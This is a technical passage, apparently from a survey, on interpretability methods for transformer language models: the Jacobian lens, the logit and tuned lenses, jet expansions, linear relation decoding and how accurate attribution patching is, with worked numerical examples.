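For an MLP block $F(h) = h + g(\mathrm{norm}(h))$, multiplying $h$ by the block's Jacobian at $h$ gives back $h$, whatever $g$ computes, because the normalization removes the scale of $h$. A lens that used each activation's own Jacobian would therefore reduce to the logit lens for that block. The J-lens avoids this because its matrix comes mostly from Jacobians at other activations, which point in different directions from $h$.

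We can instead treat the scale as a constant. The matrix is then $\tfrac15$ times the identity, and multiplying it by $(3,4)$ gives the correct $(0.6, 0.8)$. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* extends this idea to whole models. It writes every gated activation, attention step and normalisation as $A(x)x$, then freezes $A(x)$ at its value for one input. The resulting linear map reproduces the model's predicted output embedding for that input with a relative error below $10^{-13}$.

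The frozen map is exact only at the input where its matrices were frozen. If $h$ doubles from $(3,4)$ to $(6,8)$, the frozen map predicts $(1.2, 1.6)$, but the normalised vector is still $(0.6, 0.8)$. The true Jacobian at $(3,4)$ correctly predicts no change, but without its constant term it gives the wrong output even at $(3,4)$, where the frozen map gives the right one.

### Averaging over contexts

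The later layers may use the same feature in opposite ways in different contexts. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that declares "today is opposite day". Suppose the later layers give a feature a weight of +1 in 90% of contexts and −1 in the other 10%. The linear map uses the average weight, which is +0.8. This is off by only 0.2 in most contexts, but in the other 10% it is off by 1.8 and has the wrong sign. If the split is 50/50, the average is zero and the feature disappears from the lens, even though it matters in every context.

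Contexts with large derivatives also affect the average more. If nine contexts have a derivative of +1 and one has a derivative of −20, the average is −1.1, so a single context determines the sign. The Anthropic researchers found that Jacobians from individual prompts and positions were sometimes heavy-tailed. They tried using medians and filtering out outliers, but the quality of the lens didn't change much.

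Ostrow and colleagues make the effect of averaging precise. For a direction $v$ of unit length, the strength of the averaged Jacobian $\bar J$ factors into

$$\|\bar J v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

The factor $a$ is the average size of the response to a small change along $v$. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ is the fraction that remains after averaging over later token positions, and the context coherence $\rho_c$ is the fraction that remains after averaging over contexts. Both coherences lie between 0 and 1. In the 90/10 example $\rho_c$ is 0.8, and in the 50/50 example it is 0. If a feature raises a score at one token and lowers it by the same amount at the next, the two effects cancel in the average over positions, which lowers $\rho_\tau$. The J-lens therefore favours slowly varying content, such as the topic of a document, over content that changes from word to word, such as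 a part of speech.

The theory was tested on two-layer transformers trained on sequences generated from three hidden variables. A key, visible one step earlier, determined whether a variable appeared as it was or inverted. Inversions happened 0%, 12.5% or 50% of the time, depending on the variable. For an ideal Bayesian predictor, the context coherences are then 1, 0.75 and 0, and the J-lens should rank the variables in that order. It did so in the trained transformers, but the coherence of the 50% variable was much higher than zero. One explanation is that the transformer uses the key to undo the inversion, then stores the variable in a form that later steps can treat the same way in every context. If large models do this too, complete cancellation, the worst case, may be rarer than the arithmetic suggests, but the evidence so far comes from toy models on an easy task.

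None of the three factors involves how much activations vary along $v$. A direction with tiny variance can therefore dominate the lens if its effect is consistent, while a high-variance direction disappears if its effect flips sign. The J-space holds no more than a tenth of activation variance, which the Anthropic paper takes as a sign of limited capacity. But by Ostrow and colleagues' argument, the averaged Jacobian could produce a share of any size, so the low figure is weak evidence about how the model organises its computation.

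The average Jacobian can also scale directions very differently from the individual matrices. Suppose one context has the Jacobian $\mathrm{diag}(1, 0.1)$ and another has $\mathrm{diag}(0.1, 1)$. Each scales one direction ten times as much as the other, but their average, $\mathrm{diag}(0.55, 0.55)$, scales both equally. Ostrow and colleagues computed 768 Jacobians in each of four open-weight models, from Gemma-2-2B to Qwen3-14B, and found that the average differed from the individual matrices in both its singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its principal directions) and the directions themselves.

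### Regression and the average derivative

A regression can suggest an influence that does not exist. Suppose an output coordinate $y$ equals $z$, an activation at an earlier position, and the lens takes as input another activation $x$, which has no effect on $y$. Let $x$ and $z$ have mean zero, variance 1 and correlation 0.8. Regressing $y$ on $x$ gives a slope of 0.8, while the derivative of $y$ with respect to $x$ is 0. The regression predicts $y$ much better, with a mean squared error of 0.36 against 1 for the derivative. However, only the derivative correctly predicts that changing $x$ leaves $y$ unchanged.

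Stein's lemma is the reason the two slopes agree for Gaussian activations. For a function $f$ of a single variable $h$ with density $p$, and with $f(h)p(h)$ vanishing at infinity, the integration by parts reads

$$\mathbb{E}[f'(h)] = \int f'p = -\int f p' = -\mathbb{E}\big[f(h)\,(\log p)'(h)\big].$$

For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, the derivative of $\log p$ is $-(h-\mu)/s^2$, so the right-hand side becomes $\mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)/s^2$, the least-squares slope.

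With several coordinates, Yan and colleagues derive the exact gap for other distributions. If $W^*$ is the least-squares matrix, then

$$W^* - \mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(h)-\mathbb{E}f(h))\,r(h)^\top\big],$$

where $r$ is the difference between the gradient of the true log density and that of a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. The gap is zero if the activations are Gaussian, and also if $f$ is affine. Otherwise it depends on how the shape of the function and the shape of the distribution combine. For $f(h) = h^3$ with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative is always 3, while the regression slope is the kurtosis, the average of $h^4$. A Gaussian has kurtosis 3, so the slopes agree. A Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, has kurtosis 6, so the regression slope is twice the average derivative.

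Real activations are far from Gaussian. Ostrow and colleagues object to using Stein's lemma for this reason, citing heavy-tailed features and a few activations that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The Anthropic paper, which uses the lemma to motivate a lens for multi-token words, also acknowledges that activations are not Gaussian and that the output depends on more than the one activation being read. In the example with $x$ and $z$, regressing on both gives the correct slopes of 0 and 1. For a transformer, the lemma would require regressing on the activations at every relevant position together.

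Yan and colleagues measured both the nonlinear and the non-Gaussian error in Qwen3-8B and found that they shrank as the layer approached the output. To combine them, they add the squared prediction error of the best affine map to the squared size of the slope gap. This is correct only if the activations have been rescaled to have the identity as their covariance, because an error in a slope matters more where the activations are more spread out. With covariance $\Sigma$, mean $\mu$ and averaged Jacobian $\bar J$, the full accounting for the J-lens before its final normalisation is

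$$\mathbb{E}\|y-\bar Jh\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|y - W^*h - b^*\|^2 + \|(W^*-\bar J)\Sigma^{1/2}\|_F^2 + \|\mathbb{E}[y]-\bar J\mu\|^2,$$

where $b^*$ is the regression's constant. The first term is what no affine map of $h$ can predict, because of curvature or because the output depends on other activations. The second is the gap between the regression and the derivative, and the third is the cost of the missing constant. In the example with $x$ and $z$, the terms are 0.36, 0.64 and 0. Everything in the second term counts against the J-lens as a predictor, though in this example it comes entirely from a correlation that a causal method ought to ignore.

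### Jacobians at different depths

How much the later layers change an activation depends on which layer it comes from. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed the exact Jacobian of every layer on 1,000 text samples for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. The logit lens in effect treats each of these matrices as the identity. In Llama, subtracting the identity left a matrix with 96% of the full Jacobian's norm in early layers and 52% in late ones, so the approximation is poor at first and still rough near the end.

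The condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest stretching factor to its smallest, was about a million in Llama's first five layers. It dropped to between 100 and 1,000 in the middle layers and rose to between 100,000 and a million in the late layers.

Multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers shows how those layers transform a small change on its way to the output. Fernando and Guitchounts summarise each product by its effective rank, which is 4 if the matrix stretches four directions equally and reduces the rest to zero. In Llama, whose stream has 4,096 coordinates, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together. Training causes most of this collapse. In OLMo, the effective rank for all layers fell from about 326 at initialisation to about 42 at the end of pretraining. Effective rank weights each direction by its squared stretching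 factor, so a direction with a tenth of the leading gain adds little to the total but can still determine which of two tokens is more likely. The paper's conclusion that only about seven directions pass through all of Llama's layers is therefore too strong.

Repeated multiplication alone favours a few directions. If every layer stretched one direction by 1.1 and another by 0.9, the first would be about 600 times as large as the second after 32 layers. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026) analyses this compounding in networks with fixed gates, and argues that the leading directions of successive products tend to line up once the stretching factors have separated. In the trained language models, Fernando and Guitchounts found little of this alignment between neighbouring layers. They attribute the collapse mainly to non-normality. A non-normal matrix has eigenvectors that are not perpendicular,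 and it can amplify some changes strongly even when its eigenvalues are modest. When they removed the non-normal part of each Llama Jacobian and kept the eigenvalues, the effective rank rose from 7.1 to 45.4.

If a lens on early layers has a low effective rank, it maps very different activations onto nearly the same few output directions, so the top tokens may depend more on the matrix than on the activation. Averaging over contexts could reduce this problem if the dominant directions differed between contexts, but in Claude Sonnet 4.5 it apparently does not reduce it enough. The Anthropic researchers found that the J-lens vectors in the first third of the model lay in a low-rank subspace and that the readouts there were mostly noise.

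### Jet expansions

*Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the network as a sum of simpler functions, called jets, and keeps the remaining error as an explicit term. The $k$-jet of a function at a base point is its Taylor polynomial of degree $k$ there. A 0-jet is a constant, and a 1-jet is the affine approximation used in attribution patching.

A transformer is hard to split up because each layer acts on a sum. If $x_0$ is the embedded input and $x_1$ is the first block's output, the second block computes $\gamma_2(x_0+x_1)$. Chen and colleagues replace this with a weighted combination of a jet based at $x_0$ and a jet based at $x_1$, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Applying the same step to the decoder (the final normalisation and unembedding) splits a two-block network into four paths: one that skips both blocks, one through each block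 alone, and one through both. With $L$ blocks there are $2^L$ paths. The remainder is the model's output minus the sum of the paths, so the paths and the remainder always add up to exactly that output.

The role of the weights can be seen with ReLU. When $x_0 = 3$ and $x_1 = -1$, the true value is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 + x_1) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2) = 2$. The 1-jet based at 3 gives $3 - 1 = 2$ and the one based at −1 gives 0, so putting all the weight on the first is exact. When $x_0 = 1$ and $x_1 = -3$, the true value is 0 and the two jets give −2 and 0, so all the weight must go to the second. Chen and colleagues prove that residual networks whose only nonlinearity is ReLU have exact first-order expansions. But the right weights depend on the sign of $x_0 + x_1$, so they are themselves a nonlinear function of the inputs.

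The logit lens is the simplest case, the 0-jet of the decoder based at the intermediate activation $h_\ell$. The 1-jet adds a correction based on the change in the stream from $h_\ell$ to its final value $h_L$. In the two-coordinate normalisation example, let $h_\ell = (3,4)$ and $h_L = (4,3)$. The 0-jet gives $(0.6, 0.8)$, which ranks the coordinates in the wrong order. The 1-jet gives $(0.824, 0.632)$, close to the true $(0.8, 0.6)$. However, the correction uses $h_L$, which can only be obtained by running the real later layers. The higher-order lens therefore shows how the decoder combines contributions, but does not predict the output from the intermediate activation alone.

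Using a higher-order expansion does not guarantee a small remainder. The error bound for splitting a sum depends on the distance between each base point and the whole sum, and a single layer's output is usually far from the full residual stream. Chen and colleagues therefore describe the expansions as rewrites of the computation rather than approximations to it, and leave the size of the remainder to be determined by experiment. An earlier version of the work, *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024), compared the expansions' logits with the model's own on 100 sentences. For several GPT-family models, the cosine similarity was close to 1, though it varied with the model and the order of the jet.

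## Does the linear map give the model's own output?

Output agreement is the easiest kind of faithfulness to test, because any text can be used and the correct answer is whatever the model predicts. Besides top-token matches and KL divergence, researchers record where the lens ranks the model's top token, or use perplexity, which is low when the lens gives high probability to the token that comes next in the text. None of these measures requires a guess about how the model reaches its answer, so a good score is only weak evidence that the lens reaches it the same way.

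### What the tuned lens gains from its constant

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues compared the tuned lens with the logit lens on models of up to 20 billion parameters, using 16.4 million tokens of text for each. The tuned lens had lower perplexity in every comparison. The logit lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2 but produced nothing readable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top token was often the last input token.

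They also measured a systematic error, which they call bias. They averaged each lens's distribution and the model's over a whole corpus, then took the KL divergence between the two averages. For the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the average predictions of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models differ by 0.0068 bits. The divergence between two averages cannot exceed the average divergence, so a lens with 4 bits of bias diverges from the model's output by at least 4 bits on average.

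A constant can remove much of this error without using the prompt. Suppose there are only two tokens, and the model gives "the" a probability of 0.9 in one context and 0.5 in another, equally common one. A lens that always returns 0.7 has an average divergence of 0.15 bits. A lens that returns 0.5 in the first context and 0.1 in the second reproduces the difference between them, but its probabilities are too low in both, and its average divergence is 0.63 bits. The best constant prediction is the model's average distribution, which in ordinary text gives common words and punctuation the most probability.

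The early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 come close to this case. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the tuned lens was the best predictor of the model's output at every depth, but its early lead over the logit lens came almost entirely from its constant. Up to about layer 33, the two lenses' token vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. The early lead therefore shows that the tuned lens has learned which tokens are common, but it shows very little about the activation the lens reads.

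*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) addresses a similar concern about the early readouts. High-frequency tokens dominate them, but this may result from how the lens learns. The researchers therefore trained a tuned lens that the most frequent token updated a thousand times less often. That token still appeared overwhelmingly often in the early layers' top predictions, and they concluded that the pattern reflects the information in the early representations.

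The two results are compatible. If an affine map can extract little about the next token from an early activation, the training objective pushes the lens towards the model's average distribution. The frequent tokens then reflect how little information the lens can use from the activation. This doesn't show that the model first guesses "the" and later revises it. Such a guess should vary with the activation, but in Sonnet's early layers the part of the tuned lens that improves on the logit lens is the same for every activation.

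### The Jacobian lens as a predictor

The J-lens did worst in the same comparison. Its KL divergence from the model's output was higher than the logit lens's through most of the network, and all three lenses converged on the next token only in the final few layers. Its poor scores are unsurprising, because the J-lens has no constant term and averages over all later positions, while the test concerns only the next one.

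The Anthropic researchers regard the J-lens's low agreement with the model's output as "a feature rather than a defect". They didn't design it to predict the output, and in their other experiments the directions that best predicted the output were not the ones that best revealed intermediate concepts or had the largest causal effect. This defence is reasonable, but it only makes the result neutral. A lens that printed random words would also have low agreement, so evidence for the J-lens has to come from the other tests.

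### Two tests on GPT-2

A replication attempt posted on LessWrong in 2026 compared the J-lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). It fitted the J-lens first on 30 sequences and later on 150, and tested both lenses on 60 held-out prompts. Two checks make a coding error less likely. The code reproduced the logit lens exactly when the identity matrix replaced the Jacobian, and the computed derivatives matched numerical ones to within about one part in a million.

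The first measure was the median rank that each lens gave to the model's own top next token. The J-lens ranked that token worse than the logit lens did at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. At the one layer where it did better, the median ranks were 220 and 221. In GPT-2 small, the logit lens's median rank stayed between 1 and 43, while the J-lens's was in the thousands at early layers and reached about 5 to 38 only in the last two. Fitting on 150 sequences left the result essentially unchanged. The original paper found the same ordering through most of Sonnet 4.5, so this result adds little to the case against the J-lens.

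The second measure is stronger evidence against the J-lens. It scored the tokens one to five positions ahead, where a lens built from derivatives of future positions ought to have an advantage. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the J-lens was worse by 8 to 9 nats at every distance, and 8 nats is a factor of about 3,000 in probability. In GPT-2 medium the deficit was smaller, but it grew from 5.0 nats at one position ahead to 7.3 at five. If the J-lens were especially good at detecting upcoming content, the deficit should have shrunk with distance.

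This comparison calls for caution, partly because the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. Log-probability also penalizes confident errors heavily, and the J-lens is not built to give calibrated confidence, so ranks would have been a fairer measure for future tokens. The fit was also sensitive to the first positions of each sequence, and leaving out the first 32 improved the average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408. That was still far behind the logit lens on the next token, and the post gives no future-token scores for these better fits.

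The same experiments show how token frequency can distort a rank. Both lenses share a bias term that tracks token frequency. Subtracting it moved the logit lens's median rank at layer 0 from 43 to 910, and the J-lens's from 2,759 to 40,992. A random ordering of the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would give a median near 25,000, so any success the J-lens had at that layer came from the shared bias. After the correction, the J-lens still did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers.

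Another variant kept only the largest 1% of the Jacobian's entries, and the J-lens then won at 7 of 11 layers. But across the 60 prompts it produced only nine distinct top tokens, all generic filler such as commas and spaces. The remaining entries traced back to two of the few GPT-2 coordinates that have abnormally large activations. Like the constant lens in the two-token example, this variant scored well by listing common tokens regardless of the prompt. Counting the distinct top tokens is an easy way to catch this problem.

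*Anthropic's J-lens* reports that in a second test, on GPT-2 medium, the raw J-lens again scored below the logit lens on next-token agreement. The strongest directions of the Jacobian had about ten times the gain of the direct residual path, which gave too much weight to grammar and punctuation. Replacing $J$ with $J + \lambda I$ improved agreement at every layer. At layer 12, the corrected lens scored 0.294, compared with 0.275 for the logit lens.

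Most of that improvement is expected, because as $\lambda$ grows, the identity term dominates, normalisation removes the overall scale, and the lens turns into the logit lens. Only a score above the logit lens's is evidence that the Jacobian contributes to the prediction. The margin at layer 12 is small, and some samples in this test had only 32 items.

### One map for each relation

A single map per layer has to work in every context. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a separate map for each kind of fact. For "plays the instrument", the input $s$ is the middle-layer activation at the last token of the subject, such as "Miles Davis". The output is the final activation from which the model predicts the first token of the answer, "trumpet".

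To build the map, they took eight example subjects $s_i$ for a relation. Each prompt also contained the other seven examples, so that the model would give the right kind of answer. If $F$ is the model's computation from $s$ to the final activation and $J_i$ is its Jacobian at $s_i$, then

$$W = \operatorname{mean}_i J_i, \qquad b = \operatorname{mean}_i\big[F(s_i) - J_i s_i\big], \qquad F(s) \approx \beta W s + b.$$

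With $\beta = 1$, this is an average of eight first-order Taylor approximations. Hernandez and colleagues found that it underestimated how much the output changes from one subject to another. They link this to layer normalisation, which stops changes of scale from passing through. They therefore multiplied $W$ by a constant $\beta$ greater than 1, chosen once per model (2.25 for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021).

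Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, use a slightly different constant term, which makes the role of $\beta$ easier to see:

$$F(s) \approx \operatorname{mean}_i\big[F(s_i) + \beta J_i(s - s_i)\big].$$

The first term, the anchor, is the same for every subject. For capital cities, it might give "Paris" a score of 3.0 and "Rome" 2.0. If the second term for Italy adds 0.6 to "Rome" when $\beta = 1$, "Rome" scores 2.6 and the map's output is still "Paris". With $\beta = 2$, "Rome" scores 3.2 and becomes the output. Without the scaling, the anchor tends to dominate and the map gives much the same output for every subject.

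Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, measuring how often the map and the model ranked the same token first. On GPT-J, the maps reached over 60% agreement for almost half of the relations. The logit lens, a version that only added a constant vector, and a linear regression on the same eight examples all did worse. The comparison with regression is hardly fair, because eight examples leave a regression on thousands of coordinates almost entirely undetermined, whereas every Jacobian contains the derivative in every direction.

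The linear methods also failed clearly on some relations. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method gave the same answer for more than 6% of them. The methods did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that this set of answers may be too large for the model to encode linearly at a single layer.

Agreement also depended on the layer. For the sport an athlete plays, the map worked from layer 7 to layer 17 and then failed abruptly. Hernandez and colleagues propose that later layers erase facts about the subject to make room for predicting the next word. Attention may instead have already copied the sport to the position where the model will answer, so that changing the subject's activation no longer matters. Their control experiment, in which the answer came directly after the subject, fits both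 explanations. Agreement kept improving in later layers, and in that case attention doesn't need to copy anything to another position.

Such a map is sometimes more useful when it disagrees with the model's output. Hernandez and colleagues wrote 11,891 prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as Oslo being the capital of England, and GPT-J gave the true answer only 2% of the time. The relation's map, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first 54% of the time.

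Follow-up work has found the same unevenness in newer models. On OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues measured 87.5% agreement for capital cities and 7.5% for a person's father. They chose the layer and $\beta$ on the same subjects they scored, so these figures are somewhat optimistic. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) extends the test to all layers and, according to Rohweder and colleagues, shows that linearity varies with the model, the layer and the phrasing of the relation.

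High agreement can also occur because the answers are easy to predict. Both studies score only the first token. For the relation between people and their universities, OLMo's answer began with "University" for 54 of 91 people, and a map that predicts this token counts as agreeing even if it doesn't identify the university. Relations with very few possible answers, such as the gender of a name or the continent of a landmark, also scored higher than expected from the subject's representation.

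To find out what the representation contributes, Rohweder and colleagues built a variant of the J-lens from subjects of one type in the neutral prompt "{} is known for", so the lens has no access to the relation. Across 28 relations, the rank it gave to the model's answer still predicted how well the relation's own map would work, with a rank correlation of 0.74. They conclude that a relation is linearly decodable largely because the subject's activation already encodes the answer before the relation is specified. The result doesn't depend on the Jacobian in every model. On Qwen3 8B, the plain logit lens predicted the map's performance better than their lens did, with a correlation of 0.79 against 0.66.

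In a second experiment, the researchers split each map into a constant term (the anchor) and a matrix term that depends on the subject, then combined terms from different maps. They tested 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The complete map for capitals named the right capital for 12 of them. It still named 12 capitals when its matrix term was replaced with the one from the map for largest cities. The anchor alone named none. Most of the information about which relation is being asked about is therefore in the anchor, while the matrix extracts facts about the country more generally.

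Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues had reached a similar view in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. The maps picked out coarse properties shared by several relations. For example, the maps for "country of a capital city" and "country of a food" both behaved as "country of X". The affine map's constant term matters less for relations between word forms, where *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that the averaged Jacobian alone did nearly as well as the full map on GPT-J and Llama-7b.

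An activation may still contain the answer when the map fails. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained linear probes on many more examples per relation and found linearly encoded answers that Jacobians from a few examples had missed. At the best layer, the mean reciprocal rank of the correct answer (1 if it always comes first, 0.5 if it always comes second) was 0.69 for facts about people and 0.44 for facts about films. But a trained probe shows only that a linear map can extract the answer. The Jacobian describes what the model's later layers do, and those layers may extract the answer differently.

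### Reconstructing one output exactly

At the other extreme is the detached Jacobian, which serves a single prompt. With the attention weights, normalisation scales and gates frozen, the output is a sum with one matrix for each input token:

$$y = \sum_i J_i^{+} x_i.$$

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, first reported relative errors of about $10^{-3}$ in 16-bit arithmetic and $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit. The later version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reported a much smaller error using 64-bit arithmetic. The error shrinks as the precision of the arithmetic increases, so the remaining error is due to rounding, and the formula is an identity rather than an approximation. Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the same inputs gave a result far from the output. Computing the matrices for an eight-token prompt takes about 10 seconds on Llama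 3.2 3B.

As with the frozen normalisation scale, an exact output does not guarantee correct predictions of changes. The activation function SiLU, also called Swish, gives a numerical example. It is defined as $f(x) = x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. At $x = 2$, the detached method freezes $\sigma(2) = 0.881$ and uses it as the coefficient. The true slope has a second term, because $\sigma$ changes too:

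$$f'(2) = \sigma(2) + 2\,\sigma(2)\big(1-\sigma(2)\big) = 1.091.$$

| Quantity | Frozen coefficient (0.881) | Slope (1.091) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at $x = 2$ | 1.762 | 2.182 | 1.762 |
| Change from 2 to 2.5 | 0.440 | 0.545 | 0.549 |
| Change from 2 to 0 | −1.762 | −2.182 | −1.762 |

The frozen coefficient reproduces the output exactly, while the slope gets it wrong by 24%. For the small step, the slope's prediction is almost perfect and the frozen coefficient underestimates the effect by a fifth. The frozen coefficient also gets the last row right, because 0.881 is the average slope between 0 and 2. This advantage does not extend to deleting one token from a whole transformer's prompt, because the deletion would also change the other tokens' attention weights and gates.

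Exact reconstruction also shows less than it seems to, because for any input vector $x$ and output $y$, the matrix $yx^\top/\|x\|^2$ maps $x$ to $y$ exactly, and anyone can write it down without knowing how the model works. The detached Jacobian deserves more attention because it comes from the model's own weights, but it still depends on what we choose to freeze. Suppose the two branches of a gated MLP equal 2 and 3, so their product is 6. Freezing the first branch credits all 6 to the second, and freezing the second credits all 6 to the first. Golden freezes the branch that passes through the activation function. *R-Lens*, which uses the same frozen SiLU coefficient inside a J-lens and tests it on concept recovery, splits the credit evenly. All three choices give 6, so we can't choose between them by comparing outputs.

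## Gradient estimates compared with exact patching

Researchers can check attribution patching by patching the same components exactly and comparing the results. Because exact patching takes a lot of compute, the comparisons use short prompts, simple tasks and models of at most 32 billion parameters. The most common tasks are the name-swap task from the "John and Mary" prompt, factual completion, and a year task with prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 32.

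### Missed components in the Pythia models

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues ran the first systematic comparison, on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They treated each attention head's query, key, value and output, and each MLP neuron, as a separate component at each position. They assumed that a researcher would check the top-ranked components with exact patches, so they counted the forward passes needed to confirm the $K$ most important components by working down the estimated ranking. This takes $K$ passes if the ranking is perfect, but about 5,000 if it puts one of those components in 5,000th place.

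Attribution patching needed fewer passes than every alternative tested, including patching random subsets of components and patching components in blocks. But on Pythia-12B, it ranked some important components far too low. Many were queries and keys whose patches greatly changed the attention weights, which suggests that saturation was the cause.

Their first repair recomputes the softmax instead of approximating it. For queries it works as follows:

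1. Save the queries from the run that supplies the patch, and the keys and attention weights from the run that receives it.
2. Combine the new queries with the old keys and apply the softmax, which gives the exact attention weights after the patch.
3. Multiply the change in each weight by the gradient of the output measure with respect to that weight, and add up the results.

In the earlier saturation example, the ordinary gradient predicted a change of −0.020 in the attention weight. The repair uses the true change, −0.878, and approximates only what happens after the softmax. Keys take more work, because every later position may attend to a patched key. But patching one key changes only one score per query. If that score changes by $\Delta$, the key's weight goes from $w$ to $\sigma(\log\frac{w}{1-w} + \Delta)$, and the other weights are all scaled by the same factor. With this shortcut,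 repairing all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

The second repair, GradDrop, deals with cancellation between direct and indirect effects. For each of the model's $L$ layers, it blocks the gradient through that layer's output and computes a new estimate for every component. It sums the absolute values of the $L$ estimates and divides by $L-1$, because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero. In the earlier example, the direct effect was 1.00 and the indirect effect was −0.95, and a 5% error reduced the estimated total from 0.05 to 0.0025. If the model has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.0025. The combined score is $1.025/11 \approx 0.093$. This is almost twice the true effect, but a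 component with that score is much less likely to be overlooked.

On a prompt pair about which countries Barcelona and Beijing are in, the softmax repair accounted for most of the improvement among attention components in Pythia-12B. Among neurons, GradDrop recovered three conspicuous false negatives. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as expected if direct and indirect effects partly cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths. GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompt pairs, because a component whose effects cancel on one pair is often detected on another. They therefore recommend both repairs for a single pair. For averages over many pairs, they recommend only the softmax repair for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

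They also propose a check for components that the repaired method still misses. It patches random subsets of the low-ranked components and compares the average effect of subsets that contain a given component with that of subsets that do not. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on any effect that may remain hidden. The estimate is unbiased only if the components' effects are additive, which they often are not.

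All of these results concern rankings. Kramár and colleagues did not test whether the estimated effects were the right size. They also did not count false positives, because exact patching would expose those.

### How far off the estimates are

Zhang and Wang measured the size of the errors by comparing estimated and exact effects for attention heads in five model families, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Gemma-2-9B. Their main measure, top-5 relative error, is the average absolute error of the estimates for the five components with the largest true effects, divided by the range of the true effects. If the true effects run from −0.5 to 1.5 and the five estimates are off by 0.4 on average, the error is 20%.

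They tested two ways of improving the estimate. One adds the second-order Taylor term, either once for the whole patch or separately for each of several smaller steps. The other, integrated gradients, uses only first derivatives but takes them at $S$ points $t_s$ between the old activation and the new one:

$$\hat I = \delta^\top\,\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\nabla m(a + t_s\delta).$$

In the saturation example, four gradients taken at score differences of 5, 3, 1 and −1 give an estimated change of −0.890, close to the true −0.878. For a smooth function, the estimate converges to the exact effect as $S$ grows.

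| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, name swap | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, name swap | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Not run |
| Pythia-410M, name swap | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | Not run |
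| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | Not run |

On the name-swap task, the five-step correction removes more than 80% of the error in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia-410M, a single second-order step more than doubles the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to activation changes too large for a single expansion to approximate well, and smaller steps reduce the error below its original level.

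The factual results are harder to explain. The five-step correction and integrated gradients both leave an error of about 41% on Gemma-2-2B and about 64% on Pythia-410M's factual task. If too few steps were the cause, two such different approximations would probably not leave the same amount of error. On the Pythia name-swap task, going from 10 to 35 steps of integrated gradients slightly raised the error, from 17.3% to 18.5%, although more steps should bring the estimate closer to the exact effect. The reference patches may differ from the interpolated ones in some way, such as numerical precision. Zhang and Wang don't identify the cause, so Llama's 48.7% may not be curvature that a better approximation would remove.

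Larger errors in the size of estimated effects don't always come with larger errors in their ranking. On Gemma-2-2B's factual task, where the top-5 error was over 50%, the estimated and true rankings of all heads had a Kendall correlation of 0.72, so about 86% of pairs of heads were in the right order. On Pythia-410M's name-swap task, the top-5 error was 22%, but the correlation was 0.35, with about 68% of pairs in the right order. Attribution patching still did well at the top of that ranking, so much of the disorder was among heads with little effect. The second-order correction barely changed either correlation.

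The type of component matters at least as much as the task. These are the median errors for Pythia-410M over all the components tested:

| Patched component | Attribution patching | After one second-order step |
|---|---|---|
| Head output | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Neuron, before its activation function | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Neuron, after its activation function | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Residual stream at one layer | 45.4% | 13.6% |

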